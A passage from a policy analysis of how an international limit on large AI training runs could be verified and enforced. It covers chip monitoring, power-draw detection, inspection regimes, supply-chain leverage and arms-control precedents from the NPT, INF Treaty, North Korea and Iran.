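300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Each chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer in its place. Some chips, including the H100, already have such a key. A government that extracted the key could move the chip and leave a cheap computer to answer for it.

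None of this shows what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 possible mechanisms and found that those best able to show this are the least developed. Meters inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, and no working prototype existed yet. Scher and Thiergart point out that human access can often replace missing technology. An early agreement would therefore depend more on people entering buildings and reading code, which also reveals the most secrets.

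Ansari also concludes that a multilateral treaty would need the least mature tools, while a bilateral agreement could make more use of export controls, location tracking and remote shut-off. This comparison favours bilateral agreements too much. Export controls and remote shut-off are mostly ways for the United States to restrain China, and Beijing could not use them to check a data centre in Texas. If the two countries had to check each other, each would face a government as capable of tampering as any a treaty agency would face.

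### Reading the electricity

Power measurements may reveal more than earlier work suggested. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He taught a detection program to recognize the permitted activities, which were running a finished model and sitting idle. The program then had to flag anything unfamiliar, without ever having seen an example of training.

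The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when the training was disguised in five different ways. In one test, short bursts of training were hidden among permitted work, and the program caught all 188, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The weak point was the recording of permitted work, because the operator controls the chip while inspectors make the recording and could secretly train a model at the same time. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 recorded stretches that set the alarm level, the detector stopped catching one kind of hidden training altogether and gave no sign that anything was wrong. He also used a small model and did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector.

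Scale is another difficulty. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor with the same false alarm rate, the site would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm, but a real system would clearly have to combine signals from many chips before triggering an inspection.

An electricity meter also cannot measure how much useful work a chip does. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that the operator controls the chip's speed and number format, which change how many operations it performs per unit of energy. The meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran either, so someone has to check the work itself.

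### Checking the work itself

A verifier can check an operator's computing work by rerunning some of it. The operator records every job, and the verifier picks a random sample to repeat in a separate data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the records are probably accurate. The trusted centre reports only whether they matched, so the verifier never sees the model.

The records would have to be very accurate. On the assumptions used for the training times given earlier, 10²⁴ FLOP is the work of one H100 for 64 years. A site with 100,000 such chips does 100,000 chip-years of work each year, so a banned run could hide in this share of it:

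64 ÷ 100,000 = 0.064 per cent

Random checks can find even so small a share. If each record covers the same amount of work and the operator has falsified 0.064 per cent of them, the chance that 4,700 checks find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − 0.00064)⁴⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This assumes that a repeated job gives identical results, but AI models' results often vary slightly between runs. A cheat could exploit whatever difference the verifier tolerates. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch the use of thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is smaller than that, needing only about a fifth of the computation that even 2,000 chips would do in two months. A low threshold may be safer, but it makes violations harder to find in a large data centre.

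Limits on cables would reveal less, because inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers, but would be too slow for ordinary large-scale training, in which chips constantly exchange updates. But 128 H100s could still finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, so a limit that low would need smaller groups or an additional check. Slow connections would also interfere with permitted services that send images or video.

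States can already use whistleblowers, interviews and spies to check compliance, though nobody knows how reliably these would expose a small, loyal team. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually add security features in the chips, devices on the network and physical sensors, making six largely independent layers of verification. They expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

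### Three ways to check one data centre

Suppose a data centre in China holds 100,000 H100-class chips, and its operator declares that they only run finished models. If the operator secretly diverted 1,000 of them to training, it could finish a banned run in about 23 days. The United States wants to know whether that is happening, and China wants to know the same about a similar site in Texas.

| | The rival's own inspectors | An agency's inspectors | Devices that both sides have examined |
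|---|---|---|---|
| **Who learns secrets?** | The rival government | The agency, and any government with a spy on its staff | Nobody, if the devices work as designed |
| **Who can be deceived?** | The rival, if the operator stages the visit | Every member, if the operator stages the visit or an official buries a finding | Whoever missed a flaw that the other side hid in the device |
| **Who trusts the result?** | The rival. Others have to take its word. | Most members, though the two rivals will want their own evidence too | Both rivals. Others only if they could examine the devices as well. |

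American inspectors would know the technology and would badly want to catch a violation. China would assume they also wanted to learn how its engineers train models, and would show them as little as it could. Americans have the same fear, even about talks. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that a possible US–China channel for talks on AI would probably involve "intellectual property theft". Under direct inspection, a rival government would also control the findings, and might exaggerate them or ignore them to preserve good relations.

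An agency could promise to report only whether China was complying. Coe and Vaynman note that a trustworthy third party would in principle remove the conflict between openness and safety. In practice, each side has to believe that the agency would report a violation and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it, as American spies infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq. An AI agency would be a more tempting target for spies than a nuclear one, because a thief could use a stolen model immediately but would still have to build a uranium plant from stolen plans.

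Using a device to check compliance limits what anyone can steal. A secure processor might sit in a sealed box with each AI chip, compare the chip's activity with the operator's records and report only "match" or "no match". One answer a day for the whole site comes to 365 bits of information a year, while the parameters of a large model can fill a terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. The box could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it.

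The difficulty is making a processor that both governments trust. Either might hide a flaw in the design or arrange for a factory to add one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, report that no single known test gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. They propose a gateway that avoids the need for shared trust:

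1. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway calculates a hash of each message. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint: any change to the message changes it, and nobody can reconstruct the message from it.
3. The verifier receives only the hashes. An optical splitter in the cable gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can make sure that nothing else gets out.
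4. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the original messages in a secure facility. A changed message would no longer match its hash.
5. Computers in that facility check whether the declared work would really have produced those messages.

The gateway also scrambles details such as timing and message labels, in which either side could hide a signal. Cankaya and colleagues have not built one yet, but expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building over the network, but would not stop anyone from training the model or using it inside. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the model out on a disk.

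Devices would also produce alarms that only a person could resolve. If a device shows "no match", someone has to enter the building and find out whether the operator cheated or a cable came loose. That inspector should probably work for an international agency. China is more likely to admit a mixed international team than Americans alone, and other countries are more likely to believe the team's findings. Washington and Beijing could then help examine the devices, and would certainly keep spying on each other. The arrangement would still fail if either government thought the other controlled the agency.

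### "No equivalent of naval tonnage"

Some critics think no inspector could do this job. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* shortly before a Trump–Xi summit in May 2026. The paper recommends talking to China about AI but signing nothing. It argues that research which complies with a treaty looks the same as research which breaks it, and that the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its abilities. AI, in its words, has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", the measure that the Washington Naval Treaty used for battleships. A party that cheated would therefore gain an advantage over one that complied.

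The objection is right about parameters, but most proposals would count compute. Like tonnage, compute is an imperfect measure of power that outsiders can estimate from large physical objects. Kimpson's experiment also shows that training and inference can look different even in measurements of electric current alone, though so far only on one chip.

The naval example does not support the argument very well either. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, so its rivals did not need inspectors to find out. Japan's exit is a good reason to worry about members leaving, which is a separate problem. The R Street Institute's other example, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is much stronger, because the Soviet Union hid it for years while belonging to a treaty that had no inspectors.

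The objection also applies to the parts of an AI limit that do not involve large machines. A researcher improving the training method for a small permitted model could have the same notes as one working on a large forbidden model. Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as developers rely more on computation after the main training run. Training is also becoming easier to spread across distant sites. Companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one project the computers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Inspectors could probably confirm that a known data centre was not doing a very large conventional training run, but they would have much more trouble ruling out a slow run spread across many sites or the secret discovery of a better training method.

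### Who needs an agency most

The United States and China could learn a good deal about each other's data centres without an agency, because they have satellites, hackers, informants and companies that understand the technology. Most countries have little of this. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state with weak intelligence needs more cooperation from the other side before it can safely make an agreement. This implies that such states have the most to gain from an agency.

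Suppose that an agency would catch half of all violations, and that whether it catches one has nothing to do with whether a country's own spies do. A country whose spies would catch 70 per cent on their own then misses only half of the remaining 30 per cent:

1 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 85 per cent

A country whose spies would catch 5 per cent does much better out of it:

1 − 0.95 × 0.50 = 52.5 per cent

The agency adds 15 percentage points for the strong country and 47.5 for the weak one. The real gap would be smaller, because an agency gets some of its best leads from strong countries and would miss much of what they missed.

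A weak country could do little about a violation by itself, but it would know whether its own restraint still made sense. It would also have some protection against false accusations by a stronger power. In 2002 American intelligence concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, a judgement that Coe and Vaynman say rested almost entirely on presumption. Governments without spies in Iraq could not check this themselves. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. His report did not prevent the invasion, but it gave other governments a reason to refuse their support.

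An agency would be useful to the United States and China mainly for persuading others. A government that learns of a hidden data centre from an informant cannot publish its evidence without endangering the informant, and Baker and colleagues note that outsiders have trouble verifying intelligence findings. If the government tells the agency where to look, inspectors can find the chips themselves. The two powers would lose some control over the evidence, since the agency might also report that an accusation was wrong.

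## Must other countries be included, and what would bring them in?

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to trace where chips go, estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18 per cent or so is in other countries.

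The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because so little is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute China had. Still, no third country comes close to either figure.

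The two countries also train almost all the leading models. Poleg calculated from an Epoch AI database, updated in August 2026, that they account for nearly all the estimated compute that has gone into frontier models. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best model that anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

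The case for starting with two parties is fairly strong. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that the hard problems of AI oversight will need the United States and China to be directly involved, whatever international organisations do. But he is also unsure whether their joint lead will last.

How many other countries an agreement needs depends partly on where it sets the limit. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would keep 100,000 H100s busy for almost eight months, on the same assumptions as the earlier training times. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so the chips would cost about $3 billion. Few developers outside the United States and China could attempt that soon, and a two-party ban at that level might hold for a while. But Scher and colleagues would ban runs a thousand times smaller. A company could buy 1,000 H100s for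 about $31 million and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, so dozens of countries could exceed that limit if they stayed outside the agreement.

### How soon a third developer could catch up

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They base these estimates on a comparison of different countries' models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and say it is unclear how far today's most advanced models are from superintelligence.

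A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, they cut it to a ninth in two years. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could therefore reach the level at which the leaders stopped in a little over two years, without buying more chips. This assumes research continues at its old pace. If the halt in the United States and China cut that pace in half, the developer would need more than four years.

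In October 2026 the Paris company Mistral released Large 4, a downloadable model with a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported. At least one European company can evidently build a model of that size, but Poleg's figures suggest that developers outside the two leading countries still train on a much smaller scale.

Downloadable models probably make catching up easier. A company in a third country can take Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further. If the United States and China stopped tomorrow, anyone with enough chips could start about three months behind the best public models. Getting past the frontier would be harder, because the halt would end the supply of new American and Chinese models to copy, and the followers would have to make their own discoveries. But researchers whose projects had become illegal in California or Shanghai could take jobs in Paris or Abu Dhabi, and investors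 could follow them. Two years seems a reasonable guess for reaching today's frontier, but nobody has a good estimate of how long it would take to get past it.

Data centres in third countries are the other worry. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large sites planned outside the United States, China and Europe. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so these sites could run about 17 million of them. That roughly equals the whole world's current AI compute, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Developers may never build some of these sites, and Europe 2031 expects countries outside those three to have only about 11 per cent of world compute in 2031.

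American companies own much of the compute abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government could order them to respect a limit in Malaysia as well as in Texas. Chinese companies also use data centres abroad, and Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* explains that American export rules generally let them rent computing time there. A two-party agreement would therefore have to bind each country's companies wherever they operate, because otherwise they could move their training runs abroad.

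Even then, inspectors could not enter a building in Malaysia without the Malaysian government's permission, and that government could take over the site. Host countries would at least have to consent to inspections. They might do so without having helped write the main treaty, by signing a short agreement with the two founders, much as countries sign individual safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

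### The countries that make the chips

Some countries matter because of what they supply. No country makes the best AI chips by itself, and one or two companies do nearly all the work at several steps of production.

| Step | Main suppliers | Why they are hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA and others, United States | NVIDIA chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute |
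| Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon | ASML, Netherlands | Nobody else sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | It makes almost every leading AI chip |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | They make nearly all the fast stacked memory that AI chips need |

The figures for NVIDIA and TSMC come from Stanford HAI. Japan also belongs on the list because its companies supply many of the chemicals and silicon wafers that chip factories use.

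These suppliers can hold a country back considerably. The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to wider controls. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

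The United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan might therefore be enough to control the supply of new chips. Together they could refuse chips to any country that stayed outside the limit. The effect would grow as that country's existing chips wore out and fell behind newer ones. But refusing new chips would do little to stop a project that could finish in a year with chips already in place.

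Smugglers would also get some chips through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. The group of six would need help from the customs services of countries that make no chips.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply chips and chipmaking machines, would want compensation for joining. TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers would lose a lot of business if large training runs were halted, and each government would know that the group needed its cooperation. Offering every country the terms that satisfy these three would be very expensive, so separate deals with them make more sense.

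China may be a harder case than the suppliers. Every other member of the group would be an American ally or partner, and most have already helped Washington restrict China's access to chips. Beijing would have to believe that these countries would apply the same rules to American companies. If it doubted this, it would keep building its own supply chain, and the group would slowly lose its leverage over China, the largest country that might leave.

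Taiwan would also be difficult to include, because China regards it as a province and would probably refuse to sign a treaty beside it. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA to Beijing in 1971, but the agency has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States. Inspectors could monitor TSMC's factories on similar terms.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

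The superpowers had to win over other countries in the 1960s as well. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The drafts required countries without nuclear weapons to renounce them, but mentioned disarmament by the nuclear powers only in the preamble. Mexico and other countries without the bomb pressed for more, and won a stronger promise on peaceful nuclear technology and a new article on disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

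The bargain that resulted has three parts:

- Members without nuclear weapons do not acquire them, and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material.
- Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those that can help others to develop it should do so (Article IV).
- All members, including the nuclear powers, must pursue negotiations in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI).

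The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear power only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which five countries had done. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear state, by giving up its weapons. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister later that year, called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

The disarmament promise has no deadline, which has caused lasting resentment. The United States and Russia dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five nuclear powers still have arsenals. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

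The founders themselves also weakened the exchange. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to conduct nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the NPT. India could now buy the reactors and fuel that other countries had gained access to by giving up nuclear weapons.

Resentment has weakened the NPT's inspections, though it has not destroyed the treaty. North Korea, the only member to have announced its withdrawal, had other reasons. Brazil has refused to sign an Additional Protocol partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed, while Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the treaty. An AI agreement would depend even more on members accepting new inspection methods as the technology changed, so similar refusals could do it more harm.

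A training threshold would be fairer formally, because the same limit would apply to every country, but the United States and China would start with most of the chips and the best models. The draft by Scher and colleagues also lets people keep using existing AI, so a country such as Indonesia would promise not to train a large model, then rent one from a company that had trained it before the ban. Indonesia might reasonably ask what it was getting in exchange, and a promise like Article VI, with no date or amount, would be a poor answer. The founders could instead commit to supplying a fixed quantity of computing time each year, and other members could check that they had supplied it.

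### Access to chips and models as a reward

Several proposals would tie AI technology to membership. An early one came from Robert Trager and colleagues in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would work roughly like this:

1. A new international organisation sets minimum standards for how governments regulate civilian AI.
2. It examines each country's laws and how well the country enforces them, and certifies those that meet the standards. It does not license individual companies or models.
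3. Certified countries refuse imports from uncertified ones if AI went into making the goods.
4. They may also refuse to sell uncertified countries AI chips and other specialised inputs.

Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea from aviation, shipping and banking. In banking, the Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members that fights money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks become wary of doing business there, and governments that never joined the group change their laws to get off the list. A small group can set rules for many outsiders this way without a universal treaty.

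The ban on imports looks less practical now than in 2023, because so many companies use AI for ordinary work. Customs officers could hardly tell whether a chatbot had helped design an imported product. The chip controls are more workable. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which a limit on all large training runs would have to cover.

In the 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace", the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that member countries regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and prevent outsiders from undercutting them. Scher and colleagues expect an American and Chinese coalition to attract nearly all other states once governments understand the risks. The coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanction countries that still refused. Völkerrechtsblog, a site on international law, published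 a proposal for a treaty body that would monitor compliance and help transfer technology.

Giving countries chips carries the same danger as giving them reactors. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use in the 1950s, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. A country with enough donated chips could leave the agreement and start a banned training run. The founders could reduce this risk by keeping the chips in monitored data centres, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would require anyway, or by offering access over the internet to computers elsewhere. Remote access is safer for the founders because they can switch it off, but for the same reason the recipient may not want to depend on it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI would expose mid-sized powers' economies and politics to decisions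 made elsewhere.

Downloadable models also reduce what the founders can offer. A government will give up little for access to a model if it can download one nearly as good for free. Chips are a better reward because they are scarce and nobody can copy them. Newer models for medicine or farming might also be attractive, if the agreement allowed their development.

The two likely founders are competing for these customers. Veronika Blablová suggests in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that China may look like the steadier partner because American policy on access to models changes so quickly. In the same paper, the economist Alicia García Herrero sees Chinese companies' downloadable models as a strategy to become the global default, especially in poorer countries. While Washington and Beijing compete, neither can credibly threaten to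 withhold AI from a country that refuses a limit. Rivalry among nuclear suppliers caused the same difficulty in the 1970s. The two governments would therefore need a common policy on access before they could use access to recruit other countries.

### The bodies that already exist

Governments have created three international forums on AI with wide participation. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) set up two of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China led the creation of the third, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

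| | UN Scientific Panel | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 40 experts, who serve as individuals | All 193 UN member states | 38 founding states, including China, Russia and Brazil |
| **Work** | A yearly report on the evidence | Yearly meetings | Training, joint projects and cooperation on standards |
| **Position in late 2026** | First report published | First session held in Geneva | Still being set up |
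| **Can it set limits?** | No | No | It has no announced power to do so |
| **Can it inspect?** | No | No | It has no announced power to do so |

The panel reviews research on AI's capabilities and risks but does not prescribe policies. Governments discuss its reports at the Dialogue. All 193 member states were invited to the first session in the summer of 2026, which drew on the panel's first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The United States, one of the two countries most needed for an agreement, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it does not fully accept even a body that only writes reports.

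The panel could still help with a limit. If a new training method made a threshold too high, governments would need someone to explain the evidence, and many would trust a UN panel more than an American laboratory. But the panel has no right to enter a data centre or see a company's training records.

WAICO looks more like the start of a standing agency. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, which describes an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). It operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). On 6 November, the NPC Standing Committee, which acts for China's legislature between its yearly sessions, approved the agreement. China was the first country to ratify it, and WAICO had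 38 founding members by then (Cao and Sun, 2026, for the state news agency Xinhua).

WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's priorities as helping developing countries build AI skills, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. These could form part of a bargain because they offer poorer countries something they want, but they do not include inspection. Blablová thinks WAICO mostly brings projects that China was already running with individual countries under one organization, and notes that little is known about its funding.

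Any state can join WAICO. SESEC's list of the first 37 members includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States, any EU country, Japan, South Korea or India. Apart from China, no country on the list controls one of the main steps in making AI chips. WAICO could therefore bring in many countries that might one day host data centres, but its members could not cut off chip supplies to anyone who broke a limit.

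At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He is arguing for fairness, since a country that cannot build frontier AI may still suffer from its effects. The Trump administration has so far rejected global AI governance. Werbach expects this to increase China's influence in international organisations, though those organisations may come to matter less.

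China's position leaves some room for a limit. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China wants AI to remain under human control and opposes systems that train themselves into a superintelligence nobody can control. It adds that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. WAICO could become an inspectorate only if its members gave it new powers and the United States let an organisation headquartered in Shanghai into American data centres. Washington would probably find it easier to accept a new agency, or one that both founders designed together.

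## What happens when a party cheats or leaves?

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out that catching a cheat does not by itself protect anyone. His essay *After Detection – What?* argued that a government tempted to cheat will hold back only if it expects to lose more from the response than it gains by cheating. The other parties must therefore be both able and willing to respond. Iklé worried especially about willingness, since a democratic government that admits its rival has cheated may have to give up a popular agreement and pay for new weapons.

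In a bilateral agreement, the other party has to respond itself, usually by threatening to break the same limit. A standing agency reports the violation to its governing board, which can refer it to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force.

| Case | First evidence | Outcome | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Krasnoyarsk radar** (bilateral) | American intelligence, July 1983 | The Soviet Union agreed to demolish it, September 1989 | 6 years |
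| **9M729 missile** (bilateral) | American intelligence. Washington first raised it with Russia in 2013. | The INF Treaty ended, August 2019 | 6 years from the first complaint |
| **North Korea** (agency) | IAEA samples, 1992 | It left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006 | 14 years to the bomb |
| **Iran** (agency) | An opposition group, 2002 | Unresolved in late 2026 | 24 years so far |

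### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty let each side build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outwards. A large radar deep inside the country might also guide interceptors for a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. Such radars took five to seven years to build and were impossible to hide from satellites, so negotiators expected their construction to give the other side early warning of a breakout.

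The radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east. Although its receiver building was designed to be 82 metres tall, American intelligence probably missed it for a year or more after work began, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018). The United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission within months of finding it. Soviet delegates replied that the radar would track objects in space, and that nobody could judge it before it was switched on.

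The commission made no further progress, and from 1985 ministers and presidents took over the talks. Soviet leaders offered to stop building the radar if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and England. They later offered to remove the equipment in return for an American promise to stay in the treaty, and then to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States refused each time and demanded demolition down to the foundations. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed without conditions in September 1989, and a month later his foreign minister publicly called the radar a "clear violation".

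The United States had done little to force this result. In 1986 Ronald Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, but promised not to deploy more long-range missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union had. Otherwise he responded mostly by continuing existing weapons programmes. In March 1987 he told Congress that compliance with old agreements was essential for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty while the radar still stood. Washington did later make START I, which Gorbachev wanted, depend on the radar.

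Koch and colleagues conclude that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce. They doubt that America's allies, who took the radar less seriously, would have held out for six years if they had been parties to the treaty. They seem right about the allies, but their general conclusion rests on one bilateral success among four cases, and the other three included Iraq and North Korea. That success also required a Soviet leader who wanted better relations with the West. Former Soviet officials have said they knew the site broke the treaty but expected Washington to see only a technical violation, so the near certainty of being caught had not deterred them.

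Waiting also posed little risk to the United States, because the unfinished radar protected nobody. 1,000 H100 chips could complete almost a hundred training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the time between the radar's discovery and Gorbachev's promise.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

American officials said that Russia began flight tests of the 9M729 cruise missile in 2008 and disguised its range by testing it in two ways. Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the missile from a truck over less than 500 kilometres. Neither test looked like a violation by itself, but together they let Russia develop a truck-mounted missile with a banned range.

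The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the accusation rested on American intelligence. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in July 2014, but withheld many details to protect its sources. Russia replied that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. When the United States published the missile's name in 2017, Russia admitted that it existed but said it could fly only 480 kilometres. Russia also made accusations, chiefly that American launchers for missile-defence interceptors in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

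The treaty's consultative commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute. In December 2017 the United States put trade restrictions on two Russian companies and began research on a similar missile, which the treaty permitted short of flight testing. By then Russia was already deploying the 9M729. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed its container and launcher to foreign military attachés, but the Americans stayed away because a static display could not establish the missile's range. The United States gave six months' notice on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the American armed forces tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres.

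Leaving the treaty freed the United States to match Russia, but it also made the Russian missile legal. By then, restoring the treaty may not have been Washington's main goal. China had never been a party and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range, and Trump gave this as one reason for leaving. If the United States and China limited AI by themselves, a third country's progress could similarly persuade one of them to leave, even if neither had cheated.

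### North Korea's undeclared plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors start work until 1992. It said it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The inspectors could test this claim because one form of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Extraction removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was extracted. Their samples pointed to several extractions over about three years. North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted, but the inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

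The waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had extracted. American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding it, including a building whose lower floor was now buried. In February 1993 the head of the IAEA, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of both, and the agency's Board looked at the photographs in a closed meeting. North Korea said that the sites were military and refused. On 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

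The agency had found the discrepancy within months, using its own laboratories and one member's satellites, but the response was much weaker. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council's resolution in May only called on the country to reconsider, and China still abstained.

The United States then negotiated by itself. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. The following year it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed evidence of past plutonium production, and Washington considered bombing the site. Under a bilateral deal in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and IAEA inspectors stayed to watch the freeze. The deal held for about eight years, then broke down after American officials accused North Korea in 2002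 of secretly working on uranium enrichment.

North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February. The Council first imposed broad sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb.

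### Iran and the missing uranium

The Security Council acted much faster on Iran. After the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, the Council ordered the country to stop enriching uranium and later imposed several rounds of sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear work and the Council suspended the sanctions.

That deal contained a way round the veto, known as snapback. If a party complained that Iran was in serious breach, the sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran then expanded its enrichment. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used snapback to restore six Council resolutions, which Russia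 and China refuse to recognise.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

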